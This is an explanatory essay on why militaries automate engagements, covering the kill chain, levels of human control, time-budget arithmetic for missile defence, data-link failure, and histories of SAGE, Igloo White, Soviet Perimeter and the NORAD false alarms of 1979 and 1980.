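# Automation pressures in warfare: speed of engagement, vulnerable networks and the growth of military autonomy

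## Why speed and communications push militaries to automate

Military automation means giving machines tasks in war that people used to do, such as watching for an attack, identifying what is attacking, choosing a response or steering a weapon to its target. Armed forces have been doing this since at least the 1950s, long before weapons were marketed as using artificial intelligence. One recurring reason is that some attacks leave too little time for a person to decide. Another is that the radio and satellite links between people and distant weapons can fail or come under attack. But automation also makes a force depend on networks, data and software, so there is more for an enemy or an accident to disrupt, a problem scholars call the capability-vulnerability paradox.

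### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is one attempt to hit a target. Soldiers often call its sequence of steps the "kill chain". Armed forces divide the chain differently, but five stages cover most versions: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess.

When a missile approaches a warship, the ship's radar first has to detect it. The crew then has to identify it, since a missile, a friendly jet and an airliner can all show up as a dot on a screen. Someone with the authority decides whether to shoot, and with what. The ship launches an interceptor and guides it. The crew then checks whether the interceptor worked and, if it didn't, repeats the process with less time left.

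Machines have taken over some of these stages more than others. Computers have long done most of the detecting, turning raw radar echoes into tracks that show where an object is and where it is heading. Much of the firing stage is also automated. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, traces the change from gunners and bomber crews who aimed everything themselves, to laser-guided weapons that did some of the steering while a soldier on the ground marked the target, to GPS-guided weapons for which the operator only enters coordinates. Automated identification is less reliable. Software can compare an object's speed, height and course with those of known threats, or match a camera image against examples from its training, but decoys, bad weather and odd behaviour can mislead it. Some weapons also do part of the assessing. The Phalanx, a radar-guided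 gun that many warships carry as a last defence, tracks both its shells and the target and corrects its aim to close the gap between them.

Most armed forces still reserve the decision stage for people, at least officially, but software does much of the preparation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, explain its role with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making that the American colonel John Boyd introduced. Decision-support systems, which have existed since the 1970s, sort raw intelligence during the first two steps and then rank possible courses of action for the person who decides at the third. Although the commander still chooses, Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* (2026) that this software already shapes the choice, because algorithms increasingly determine which information the commander sees and which targets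 come first.

### Levels of human control

Three terms describe how much a person decides. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person.

A weapon with a human on the loop can also be an autonomous weapon system, which confuses many people. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, gives the Phalanx gun in its autonomous mode as an example of a human on the loop. Under the Pentagon's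 definition, the gun in that mode is an autonomous weapon system even with a sailor at the console. The think tank's example of a human in the loop is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software picks out possible targets in drone footage and passes them to people.

In practice, having an operator in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or unsure, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does.

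These terms are less precise than they sound. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the Pentagon revised its rules in 2023, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon has its own middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates this with a human in the loop, but gives an example that shows how rough the match is. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the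 formation, since the group that a person selected no longer exists.

"Automatic" and "autonomous" are hard to separate for a related reason. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, tried to distinguish them in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It called a system automated if it follows prescriptive rules without deviation, and autonomous if it can devise different courses of action and choose among them based on its information about the situation. By this test a landmine is clearly automatic, and the Phalanx largely is too, since it applies preset rules about which objects count as threats. But the Phalanx also selects and engages targets with no further input, which makes it autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The board's test concerns how the machine reaches its choice, while the Pentagon's depends on whether a person has to act after switching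 the machine on, so a very simple device can meet it. Just Security makes the same point about the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars.

The Defense Science Board conceded that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. Briefing slides from the earlier task force behind the board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommend that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

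A more practical difficulty is that the level of human control often depends on a setting or an order. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under the supervision of an operator "on the loop". But operators in the field make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. Shurkin claims in *The Future of War Part 1* that most modern weapons could go "full auto" with easy modifications. This is a blogger's generalisation and probably too strong for some weapons. But if it is even partly right, the technology determines only how autonomous a weapon can be, and pressure on commanders can move it from one category of control to another overnight.

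### The pressure of time

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study listed six operational problems that autonomy could ease: the need for rapid decisions, large or varied data, intermittent communications, complex coordination, dangerous missions, and long-endurance missions. The need for speed is first on the list and is the oldest of the six arguments for autonomy.

Adams (2001) made an early version of this argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, and reprinted there in 2011. He argued that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex for them to follow, and that the volume of data from these systems would make it hard for anyone to intervene. A later article from the same college, *From Reliability to Fit*, repeats the concern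 about speed and complexity and adds a point from the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues that problems of control can get worse as the AI gets better.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that American targeting doctrine now states that the speed of future warfare, together with rivals' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage on autonomy is in a chapter on the future, so it doesn't strictly contradict the official's statement.

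Adams's forecast was about war as a whole, but it can be checked with arithmetic for one narrow kind of fight, as in the earlier warship example. The time budget is the time between detecting an attack and the last moment at which a response still works.

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile that flies just above the water stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. The distance at which a radar can first pick it up is roughly

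distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. (Pure geometry gives a factor of 3.57. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so they follow the curve a little further. Engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is, which raises the factor to 4.12.)

With the radar 20 m above the sea and the missile 5 m above it, the formula gives about 27.6 km. If the ship has to stop the missile 5 km out, the missile has 22.6 km to cover, which takes about 75 seconds at 300 m/s (a little under the speed of sound) and 25 seconds at 900 m/s.

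Not all of that is thinking time. Say the radar and its computer need 8 seconds to settle on a reliable track, and the interceptor, which averages 900 m/s, needs 5.6 seconds to fly out to the 5 km mark. The time left for a decision is

(distance to cover ÷ missile speed) − tracking time − interceptor flight time

which comes to about 62 seconds for the slow missile and 11.5 seconds for the fast one. If an operator needs 10 seconds to look at a track and approve a shot, one operator can handle six slow missiles arriving together, but only one fast one. Nothing about the operator's skill or alertness will save the ship from the second fast missile.

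These numbers are made up for a simplified ship, and a real one has several operators and more than one layer of defence. The example still illustrates how missile speed limits the time for a decision. When the missile became three times faster, that time shrank by a factor of more than five, because tracking and interceptor flight take 13.6 seconds however fast the missile is. Above roughly 960 m/s, there isn't enough time for even one ten-second decision. At about 1,660 m/s, no decision time is left, so a ship that waits for approval cannot intercept the missile in time.

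Putting a person on the loop instead of in it lets the system engage many missiles at once, because it no longer waits for approval. But the supervisor still has only 11.5 seconds to notice and stop a mistaken shot, and must divide that time among all the tracks on the screen. Detecting the missile earlier would give the crew more time. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle pick up the same missile from about 235 km, which would extend the decision time for the fast missile from 11.5 seconds to about four minutes. But the aircraft has to send its data to the ship by radio, so the crew loses the extra time if the connection fails.

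### Too much to look at, too few people

The second missile in the example is a problem of numbers as much as of speed, and militaries have treated it that way. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defenders can deal with one by one. This permission did not cover selecting people as targets.

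The volume of data also pushes militaries to automate, even outside missile defense. Satellites, drones and radars collect far more than analysts can examine, so Wood and colleagues consider software help with the sorting increasingly unavoidable. The Defense Science Board drew a comparison with the American payment-card industry, which was already monitoring more than 1,200 transactions a second, too many for human staff to check, with automated tools that flagged fraud within 10 milliseconds. The comparison slightly overstates the case for military automation, though, because wrongly blocking a card does much less harm than a military error can.

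Militaries also automate to spare people. Machines can go where a crew would probably die, and they don't need sleep. Shurkin adds a political motive, arguing that Western states cannot return to conscription and that robots are therefore their only way to build large forces. Whether robots save as many personnel as he hopes depends on how much each one can do alone. In 2016 the Defense Science Board found that the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles were remotely operated, not autonomous. Remote control protects the pilot but still ties that pilot to one aircraft. For a few people to operate many machines, the machines have to do more by themselves. Until they do, each one depends on a connection to its operator.

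### Links that can fail

That connection is a data link, which carries sensor data and orders between people, sensors and weapons by radio, satellite or cable. For a remotely piloted drone, the link sends the camera picture to the operator and steering commands back to the drone. Two things can go wrong with a data link even when all the equipment works.

One reason to automate drones is the delay in controlling them by satellite. Many communications satellites sit about 36,000 km above the equator, so even at the speed of light, a picture takes around a quarter of a second to travel from the drone through the satellite to the operator. The operator's command takes another quarter of a second to travel back. A truck driving at 72 km/h moves 10 m in that half second. Compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through relay stations all add to the lag. An operator can tolerate this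 delay when watching a building, but it is a problem when steering a drone into a moving vehicle.

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. A jammer doesn't have to decrypt or understand the message. It only has to produce enough noise at the receiver, and being closer helps because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger. Operators can make jamming harder by hopping between frequencies, using antennas that receive from only one direction, or running a cable to the weapon, but each of these adds weight, reduces range or costs money.

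A designer has to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses its communications link. It can circle and wait, fly home, crash harmlessly or continue its mission. The most limited way to continue is terminal guidance, in which onboard systems steer the weapon through the last part of its flight without its operator. Just Security gives the example of early Switchblade 600 drones, which an operator piloted for most of the flight but which could pursue a target the operator had already selected even if the connection was lost. Wood and colleagues treat this kind of "last mile targeting" as its own use of AI, separate from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

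Under the 2012 directive, if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not go on to select new targets that no authorised person has chosen. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a weapon has followed this rule. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating rivals with no data connection between the operator and the drone. As Just Security recounts, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

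Militaries have more ways to deal with broken links than with a lack of time, which matters for policy. A missile travelling at 900 m/s leaves no time for a long decision, however good the equipment. Better radios can sometimes overcome jamming, and a commander can also accept losing some drones. Autonomy is one of several answers to jamming, though often a cheap one.

### When a faster decision does not help

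The case for automating to gain speed depends on human decisions being the main source of delay and on the system labelling objects correctly. If either assumption is false, much of the benefit is lost.

Suppose that a strike on a truck takes an hour: 35 minutes to find the truck in drone footage, 5 to decide whether to strike, and 20 for an aircraft to arrive. Software that makes the decision instantly saves 5 minutes. Better search software or a closer aircraft could save more and still leave the decision to a person. Faster decisions may also create work elsewhere. Lindsay (2023), in the *Texas National Security Review*, counts "unmanageable administrative complexity" among the unintended consequences of automation, along with human suffering that goes unnoticed in long, limited conflicts.

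Identification is the more serious worry. In the ship example, 8 seconds of tracking gave the crew a position, a speed and a heading, but not an identity. If the track belongs to an airliner, a faster decision only brings the mistake forward and leaves less time in which somebody might catch it. Small error rates also add up. A system that mistakes one harmless aircraft in a thousand for a threat will mark ten out of 10,000 for attack. Watson regards decision speed as a real military advantage, but she warns that small data errors can cascade through connected systems and concludes that armed forces have to govern their speed as well as increase it.

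Some military thinkers have a deeper objection to automation. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the view in *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' basic manual, that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" because it takes awareness of the situation and the creativity to find a practical solution. This seems right about a general planning a campaign, but it is less convincing about the sailor with 11.5 seconds, who has no time to be creative and is in effect applying a rule.

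An essay in The Cipher Brief restricts its case for speed to decisions in which the gap in speed between attacker and defender settles the outcome. In those decisions, it argues, a person at the "decide" step limits the speed of the whole decision cycle. An opponent who removes that person then puts pressure on everyone else to follow. The essay also criticizes human approval that exists in name only. A reviewer who redoes the machine's analysis loses the time the machine saved, while one who doesn't can catch obvious errors but cannot tell whether the reasoning behind a target was sound. The essay recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can really check it, or else admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the safeguards for that. A ship's crew cannot slow the system against a salvo of fast missiles, but it can narrow the task, for instance by letting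 the system fire only at objects that come in low, fast and straight at the ship.

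## Air defence computers and the sensor barrier in Laos, 1958–1972

Some weapons could steer themselves well before armed forces had digital computers. In 1943 Germany and the United States both began using torpedoes that homed on the noise of propellers. The German T5 compared the sound reaching underwater microphones on either side of its nose and turned towards the louder side. It couldn't tell one ship from another, so submarine captains had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing, and Allied ships began towing noisemakers to draw the torpedoes away. Each torpedo worked alone, but in the 1950s and 1960s the United States connected sensors, computers and weapons over hundreds of kilometres, first to stop Soviet bombers and then trucks in Laos.

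### SAGE and the jet bomber

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American planners began to worry about jet bombers attacking across the Arctic. Air defence still relied on radar operators reading each aircraft's position off a screen and phoning it to a control centre, where someone else marked it on a large board. A bomber flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute, so if its position took two minutes to reach the board, the bomber had already moved 30 km. Dozens of bombers would have been too many for the staff to plot, and a single one that got through could destroy a city.

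The Air Force's solution was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed. The system linked 23 sites across the United States and Canada, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. MITRE, a non-profit company that helped engineer SAGE, explains that telephone lines carried radar detections to the nearest direction centre, where an IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7, processed them. *Popular Electronics* (1956) listed the system's other inputs, including weather data, reports from ground observers and the flight plans of friendly aircraft.

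The computer joined successive detections into tracks and displayed them on dozens of screens. An operator selected a track by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at it. Others decided whether it was hostile and assigned an interceptor or a missile, and the computer worked out where the weapon and the target would meet. If a bomber is 300 km away and closing at 15 km a minute, and an interceptor flies straight at it at 20 km a minute, they meet after about 8.6 minutes, some 170 km from where the interceptor started. Whenever the bomber turned, the computer had to recalculate the meeting point, and it had to do this for every pairing of weapon and target in its sector. It ran at 75,000 instructions per second, according to *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse*, a post on the Chicago Boyz blog.

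SAGE sent commands by data link directly to interceptors with the right equipment. On some of them the commands fed the autopilot, so a computer on the ground steered the aircraft until the pilot took over for the attack. SAGE also steered BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, for most of its flight. Near the target the missile's own radar took over, an early example of terminal guidance. People still chose the targets and ordered the launches, so in today's terms SAGE kept a human in the loop, although machines did the tracking and much of the steering.

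SAGE never faced a real attack, so any account of its weaknesses is partly guesswork. Jammers could blind its radars and interfere with its radio links to interceptors and to radar ships and aircraft off the coast, though they could not affect its telephone lines. In the Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1962, American and British bombers used jammers against North America's defences, and some of the bombers got through.

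The direction centres were also easy to destroy. Their blockhouses could withstand a blast pressure of only 5 pounds per square inch, according to Wikipedia's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment*. A one-megaton bomb exploding in the air produces about that much pressure 7 km away. Each centre had two computers in case one broke down, but a bomb would destroy both.

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, ten months before the first SAGE direction centre opened. Neither interceptors nor BOMARC could stop a warhead falling from space, and an attacker could use missiles to destroy the centres before sending any bombers. The Computer History Museum notes that by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, missiles had become the main threat and the system's value was questionable. The centre at Minot, North Dakota, began work in June 1961 and closed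 in May 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Other sites stayed open until 1982 because bombers remained a threat, but separate nuclear warning systems handled missile detection.

### From sensor to air strike

The second network, Igloo White, monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and footpaths through southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into Laos because the country was officially neutral. The jungle also hid supply trucks from aircraft.

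By 1966 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. A group of scientists known as the Jason Summer Study recommended a barrier of sensors and mines, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes some of the ideas that the project discarded. One was to have pigeons carry explosives and land on trucks, but among other problems, the pigeons couldn't distinguish communist trucks from others.

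The system began operating in late 1967. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, describes how it worked. Aircraft dropped sensors in strings along known or suspected routes. Acoustic sensors came down by parachute, caught in the trees and transmitted sounds. Seismic sensors fell through the branches, buried their noses in the soil and picked up vibrations from passing vehicles. A later model combined the two, so that an analyst who saw signs of movement could switch on the microphone and listen for engines. Early sensors transmitted continuously until their batteries ran out. From October 1968, newer ones could count vibrations without transmitting and send the total when an operator requested it, which added about 15 days to their expected life.

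Relay aircraft circled within range of the sensors and passed their signals to the base at Nakhon Phanom, in Thailand. The main type, the EC-121R, carried 15 to 22 people, and the Air Force worried about losing all of them to a single missile. It tested a small remotely controlled aircraft that was expected to do the job at a fifth of the cost, but a pilot still went along in case the radio control failed, and the engine proved unreliable. The system had been designed to watch Laos without soldiers on the ground, but it still needed aircrews to relay its signals.

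At Nakhon Phanom, a unit called Task Force Alpha stored the signals in IBM computers and matched them to the sensors' recorded positions. One activation meant little, but a sequence along a road gave a convoy's direction and speed. Suppose trucks set off one string of sensors at 9:00 and another, 4 km further on, at 9:12. They are travelling at 20 km/h and should reach a point 5 km beyond the second string at 9:27. Analysts used such estimates to choose where aircraft could meet the convoy.

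At first the analysts passed each target to a flying command post, where a controller decided which aircraft to send. When the main bombing campaign, Commando Hunt, began in November 1968, the task force gained direct control of some aircraft. A power failure that month blacked out the radar screens of the detachment that relayed the task force's orders to pilots. The controllers radioed the aircraft themselves, which worked well enough that the Air Force eliminated the detachment. Under a later method, Commando Bolt, crews bombed map coordinates calculated from the sensors' positions. William McBride, a former commander of the task force, estimated that the centre was tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes.

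People always made the decision to strike, so this system also had a human in the loop. But the analyst who recommended a Commando Bolt strike worked only from sounds and vibrations, and the crew bombed a calculated point in the dark, so neither had much chance of noticing if the target was wrong.

### What it cost and how many trucks it hit

An Air Force report from the period, *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, describes the programme as "exceedingly costly and complex". Nalty puts the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion and the related laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications at another $450 million. Running costs were about $200 million a year. Elsewhere he writes that operating the barrier cost at least as much as the initial $2 billion. Over about five years, $200 million a year comes to only about $1 billion, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the larger one includes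 costs that the smaller one leaves out.

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons. Its original claim for the 1970–71 season was 20,926, about six times the number of trucks in southern Laos at any given time, which Task Force Alpha estimated at about 3,375 at the end of that season. A damaged truck might be repaired and counted again, and North Vietnam was importing replacements, but it had acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later acknowledged that claims had at times exceeded the entire truck inventory by a factor of two.

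The crews may have believed their own reports. They attacked mostly at night and judged the results by fires and explosions. The North Vietnamese sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks, so that gunfire would produce a convincing blaze. When gunship crews tried to videotape their attacks, photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck.

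Air Force analysts then assigned a tonnage of destroyed cargo to each type of fire or explosion, added up the tonnages and subtracted the total from their estimate of what had entered the trail. Any overcounting by the crews therefore lowered the estimate of supplies reaching South Vietnam. For 1970–71 the Seventh Air Force calculated that 11.7% of 60,158 tons had got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the secretary of defense's office, thought that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail over the whole campaign had reached the battlefield.

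The Defense Intelligence Agency accepted that the bombing was succeeding, but the CIA questioned the Air Force's findings. In a White House review in 1969, the CIA, the State Department and the secretary of defense's office argued that communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads of supplies a day from outside. This objection is stronger than the dispute over truck counts because it holds even if the Air Force's figures were right. The 11.7% that supposedly got through in 1970–71 was about 7,000 tons, or 39 tons a day over a six-month season. If a truck carried 3 or 4 tons, that would be 10 to 13 truckloads a day, roughly what the sceptics said was enough.

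### Were the sensors fooled?

The Jason scientists had warned in 1966 that the enemy might trick the sensors. Dinh Duc Thieu, the North Vietnamese general in charge of logistics, said that his side could recognise an aircraft dropping sensors because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the sensor seemed to fall more slowly than a bomb. Nalty writes that once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor was, they could destroy, avoid or deceive it, "perhaps" by playing a recording of truck noises. He seems to consider the recordings plausible but unproven.

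The sensors also produced false signals that the enemy had not caused. Voices on the tapes sometimes belonged to ground crews at an airfield in Thailand or to the Saigon police, whose radios interfered with the signal. Devices for detecting petrol engines also reacted to lightning.

There is firmer evidence that anti-aircraft guns weakened the network. To plant a string of sensors accurately, a pilot had to fly low, straight and level. In February 1971 the Seventh Air Force temporarily stopped planting sensors near two of the main mountain passes and around the supply hub of Tchepone, because the guns there had made it too dangerous.

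The most serious failure became clear in March 1972, when North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery. Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the network had missed so much equipment. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that it had covered only the known roads, and that much of the equipment had probably travelled at least part of the way on others. The trail may eventually have included 19,000 km of roads and paths. Sensors could detect traffic only on routes the Americans had already found, so the gaps in their knowledge of the trail probably mattered more than any attempt to fool the sensors with a tape recorder.

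### Westmoreland's ten years

In October 1969, while the Air Force was still expanding the barrier, General Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, told the Association of the United States Army that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would allow enemy forces to be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously". He still wanted mobile troops to manoeuvre the enemy into positions where firepower could destroy them.

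His optimism had some basis. During the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, sensors had found targets for artillery and aircraft. But at Khe Sanh the North Vietnamese had massed around a known location, whereas on the trail they were scattered and hidden.

Progress after the speech was similarly uneven. Weapons quickly became more accurate, and in combat tests in spring 1971, fighters carrying their own laser equipment scored direct hits in 61% of attacks. Finding targets remained much harder. Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's head of operations, doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

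The Air Force shut down the Igloo White computer at the end of 1972. American commanders never seriously considered handing the system over to South Vietnam, because they thought it too expensive and too complex. Westmoreland's ten years ended in 1979 without an automated battlefield. The Army later tried again with Future Combat Systems, a programme of networked vehicles, sensors and robots, but cancelled it. Breaking Defense (2018) recalled that failure when Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, promised another leap ahead. Milley spoke to the same association that Westmoreland had addressed 48 years earlier. His plans depended on robotics, artificial intelligence and other technologies that did not yet exist, according to *Army Chief Wants Robotic Vehicles, AI for Future Battles* (2018).

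## Nuclear warning and the Soviet Perimeter system

A Soviet bomber would have needed hours to cross the Arctic, which gave SAGE's operators time to plot it and send interceptors. A missile would arrive in about half an hour, and the United States had almost no way to stop it. Its leaders could only decide whether to fire back, and in that time they might be killed or cut off from their forces. The United States responded mainly with earlier warning and quicker procedures. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were killed.

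### Launch on warning

By the early 1960s, American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary. Satellites that detected the heat of a missile's exhaust later raised this to 25 or 30 minutes. For missiles fired from submarines near the American coast, the warning was three to seven minutes. The White House aide William Odom said a false alarm of such a launch off Oregon made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

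Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. It appeals to countries that keep missiles in silos at known positions, because the attack may destroy any missile still in its silo. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, such as submarines at sea. Leaders who choose this have to trust that enough weapons and someone who can order their use will survive.

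Launching on warning shortens deliberation because the decision must be made before the warheads arrive. Suppose satellites report a launch 28 minutes before impact, and the president waits for radar confirmation, which comes 15 minutes before impact. If the staff need 3 minutes to assess the data and reach the president, and 5 to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos, 7 minutes remain for the decision. (The 3- and 5-minute figures are invented, but Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, puts the decision time at three to seven minutes in his memoir.) Acting on the satellites alone would leave 20 minutes, but the decision would then rest on one kind of sensor. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, there would be no time to decide. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled if the warning proves false.

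Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became an established option in war plans. Before that, commanders had put more weight on confirming that an attack was real.

### How Perimeter would have worked

Soviet planners seem to have relied less on launching early. They expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with what remained, so they would have used a warning mainly to ready their forces. This plan could fail even if the missiles survived, because the strike might kill the people authorized to launch them or destroy the cables and radio stations that carried their orders.

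Colonel Valery Yarynich helped perfect Perimeter, a Soviet system that West Hawaii Today (2012) describes as "partially automatic" and dates to 1985. Russia has not released the records that would settle how it worked. Most descriptions come from interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, often retold secondhand. They suggest roughly the following sequence.

During a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on, and it would monitor for signs of a nuclear attack. In a 1992 interview quoted in Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, a popular retelling, the retired general Varfolomei Korobushin listed these signs as "a combination of light, radioactivity, and overpressure" (the pressure from a blast wave). Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds seismic data. Lightning produces a flash and an earthquake shakes the ground, but it is hard to think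 of anything except a nuclear explosion that would set off all the sensors together.

If the sensors detected explosions, the system would try to contact the General Staff in Moscow. If nobody answered, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker, three duty officers in Beudot's account. They could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders by radio from the air to the surviving missiles. The rockets were designed to get the orders through even if an attack had destroyed the cables and radio masts on the ground.

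The crew's role is the most uncertain part of the system. The National Security Archive calls Perimeter semi-automatic and says the people in the bunker would launch the rockets. In other descriptions, the sensors launch the rockets directly once the leadership has lifted a block. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement about how Perimeter functioned and even whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The evidence best supports a system that leaders had to activate and that probably left the last step to a few officers. Much less evidence supports the legend of a "dead hand" that was always ready to destroy the United States without anyone's involvement.

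Even if the officers had the final say, it is unclear what their judgment would have added. Cut off from Moscow, they would have had the same sensor readings as the machine and little to check them against.

### Did it reduce haste or add a risk?

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* passage in which two interviewees, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter's purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning can err by firing at a false alarm or by waiting while a real attack destroys the ability to respond. With Perimeter switched on, waiting is less dangerous because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders even though it was kept secret from the Americans, but the secrecy meant it could not deter an American attack.

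The argument is good, but it was made in hindsight, and one of the people making it had helped to build the system. Nobody knows whether the system would have calmed a frightened Politburo.

Perimeter also created a new way for a nuclear war to start by accident. If, during a crisis, the sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack and the links to Moscow had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000, provided the two failures were unrelated. But one event could cause both. An accidental nuclear explosion near the General Staff, or a terrorist's bomb, would set off the sensors and cut the links to Moscow at the same moment. Blair was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation to issue launch orders.

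Perimeter may have made a hasty launch by the Kremlin less likely while creating a small chance of a launch that nobody in the Kremlin wanted. Which effect was larger depends on how Soviet leaders would have behaved without it. If they already intended to wait for explosions on Soviet soil, Perimeter could have done little to reduce the risk of a hasty launch.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system for the United States and Canada, was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False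 Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive considers this story a distortion.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that NORAD staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and that the warning satellites had detected no launches either. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, while the Archive's documents suggest that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its assessment.

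The false alarms of June 1980 came from a failed 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs what followed. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

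NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, since no satellite or radar had detected anything. But false missile counts kept appearing, at one point reaching 2,020. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, although a Senate report found that every command post was by then convinced the data were wrong. This set off further procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert ended at 2:58, after 33 minutes.

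NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings recurred. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within three and a half minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to stand down. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators tend to follow their checklists even when they have good reason to distrust the screen.

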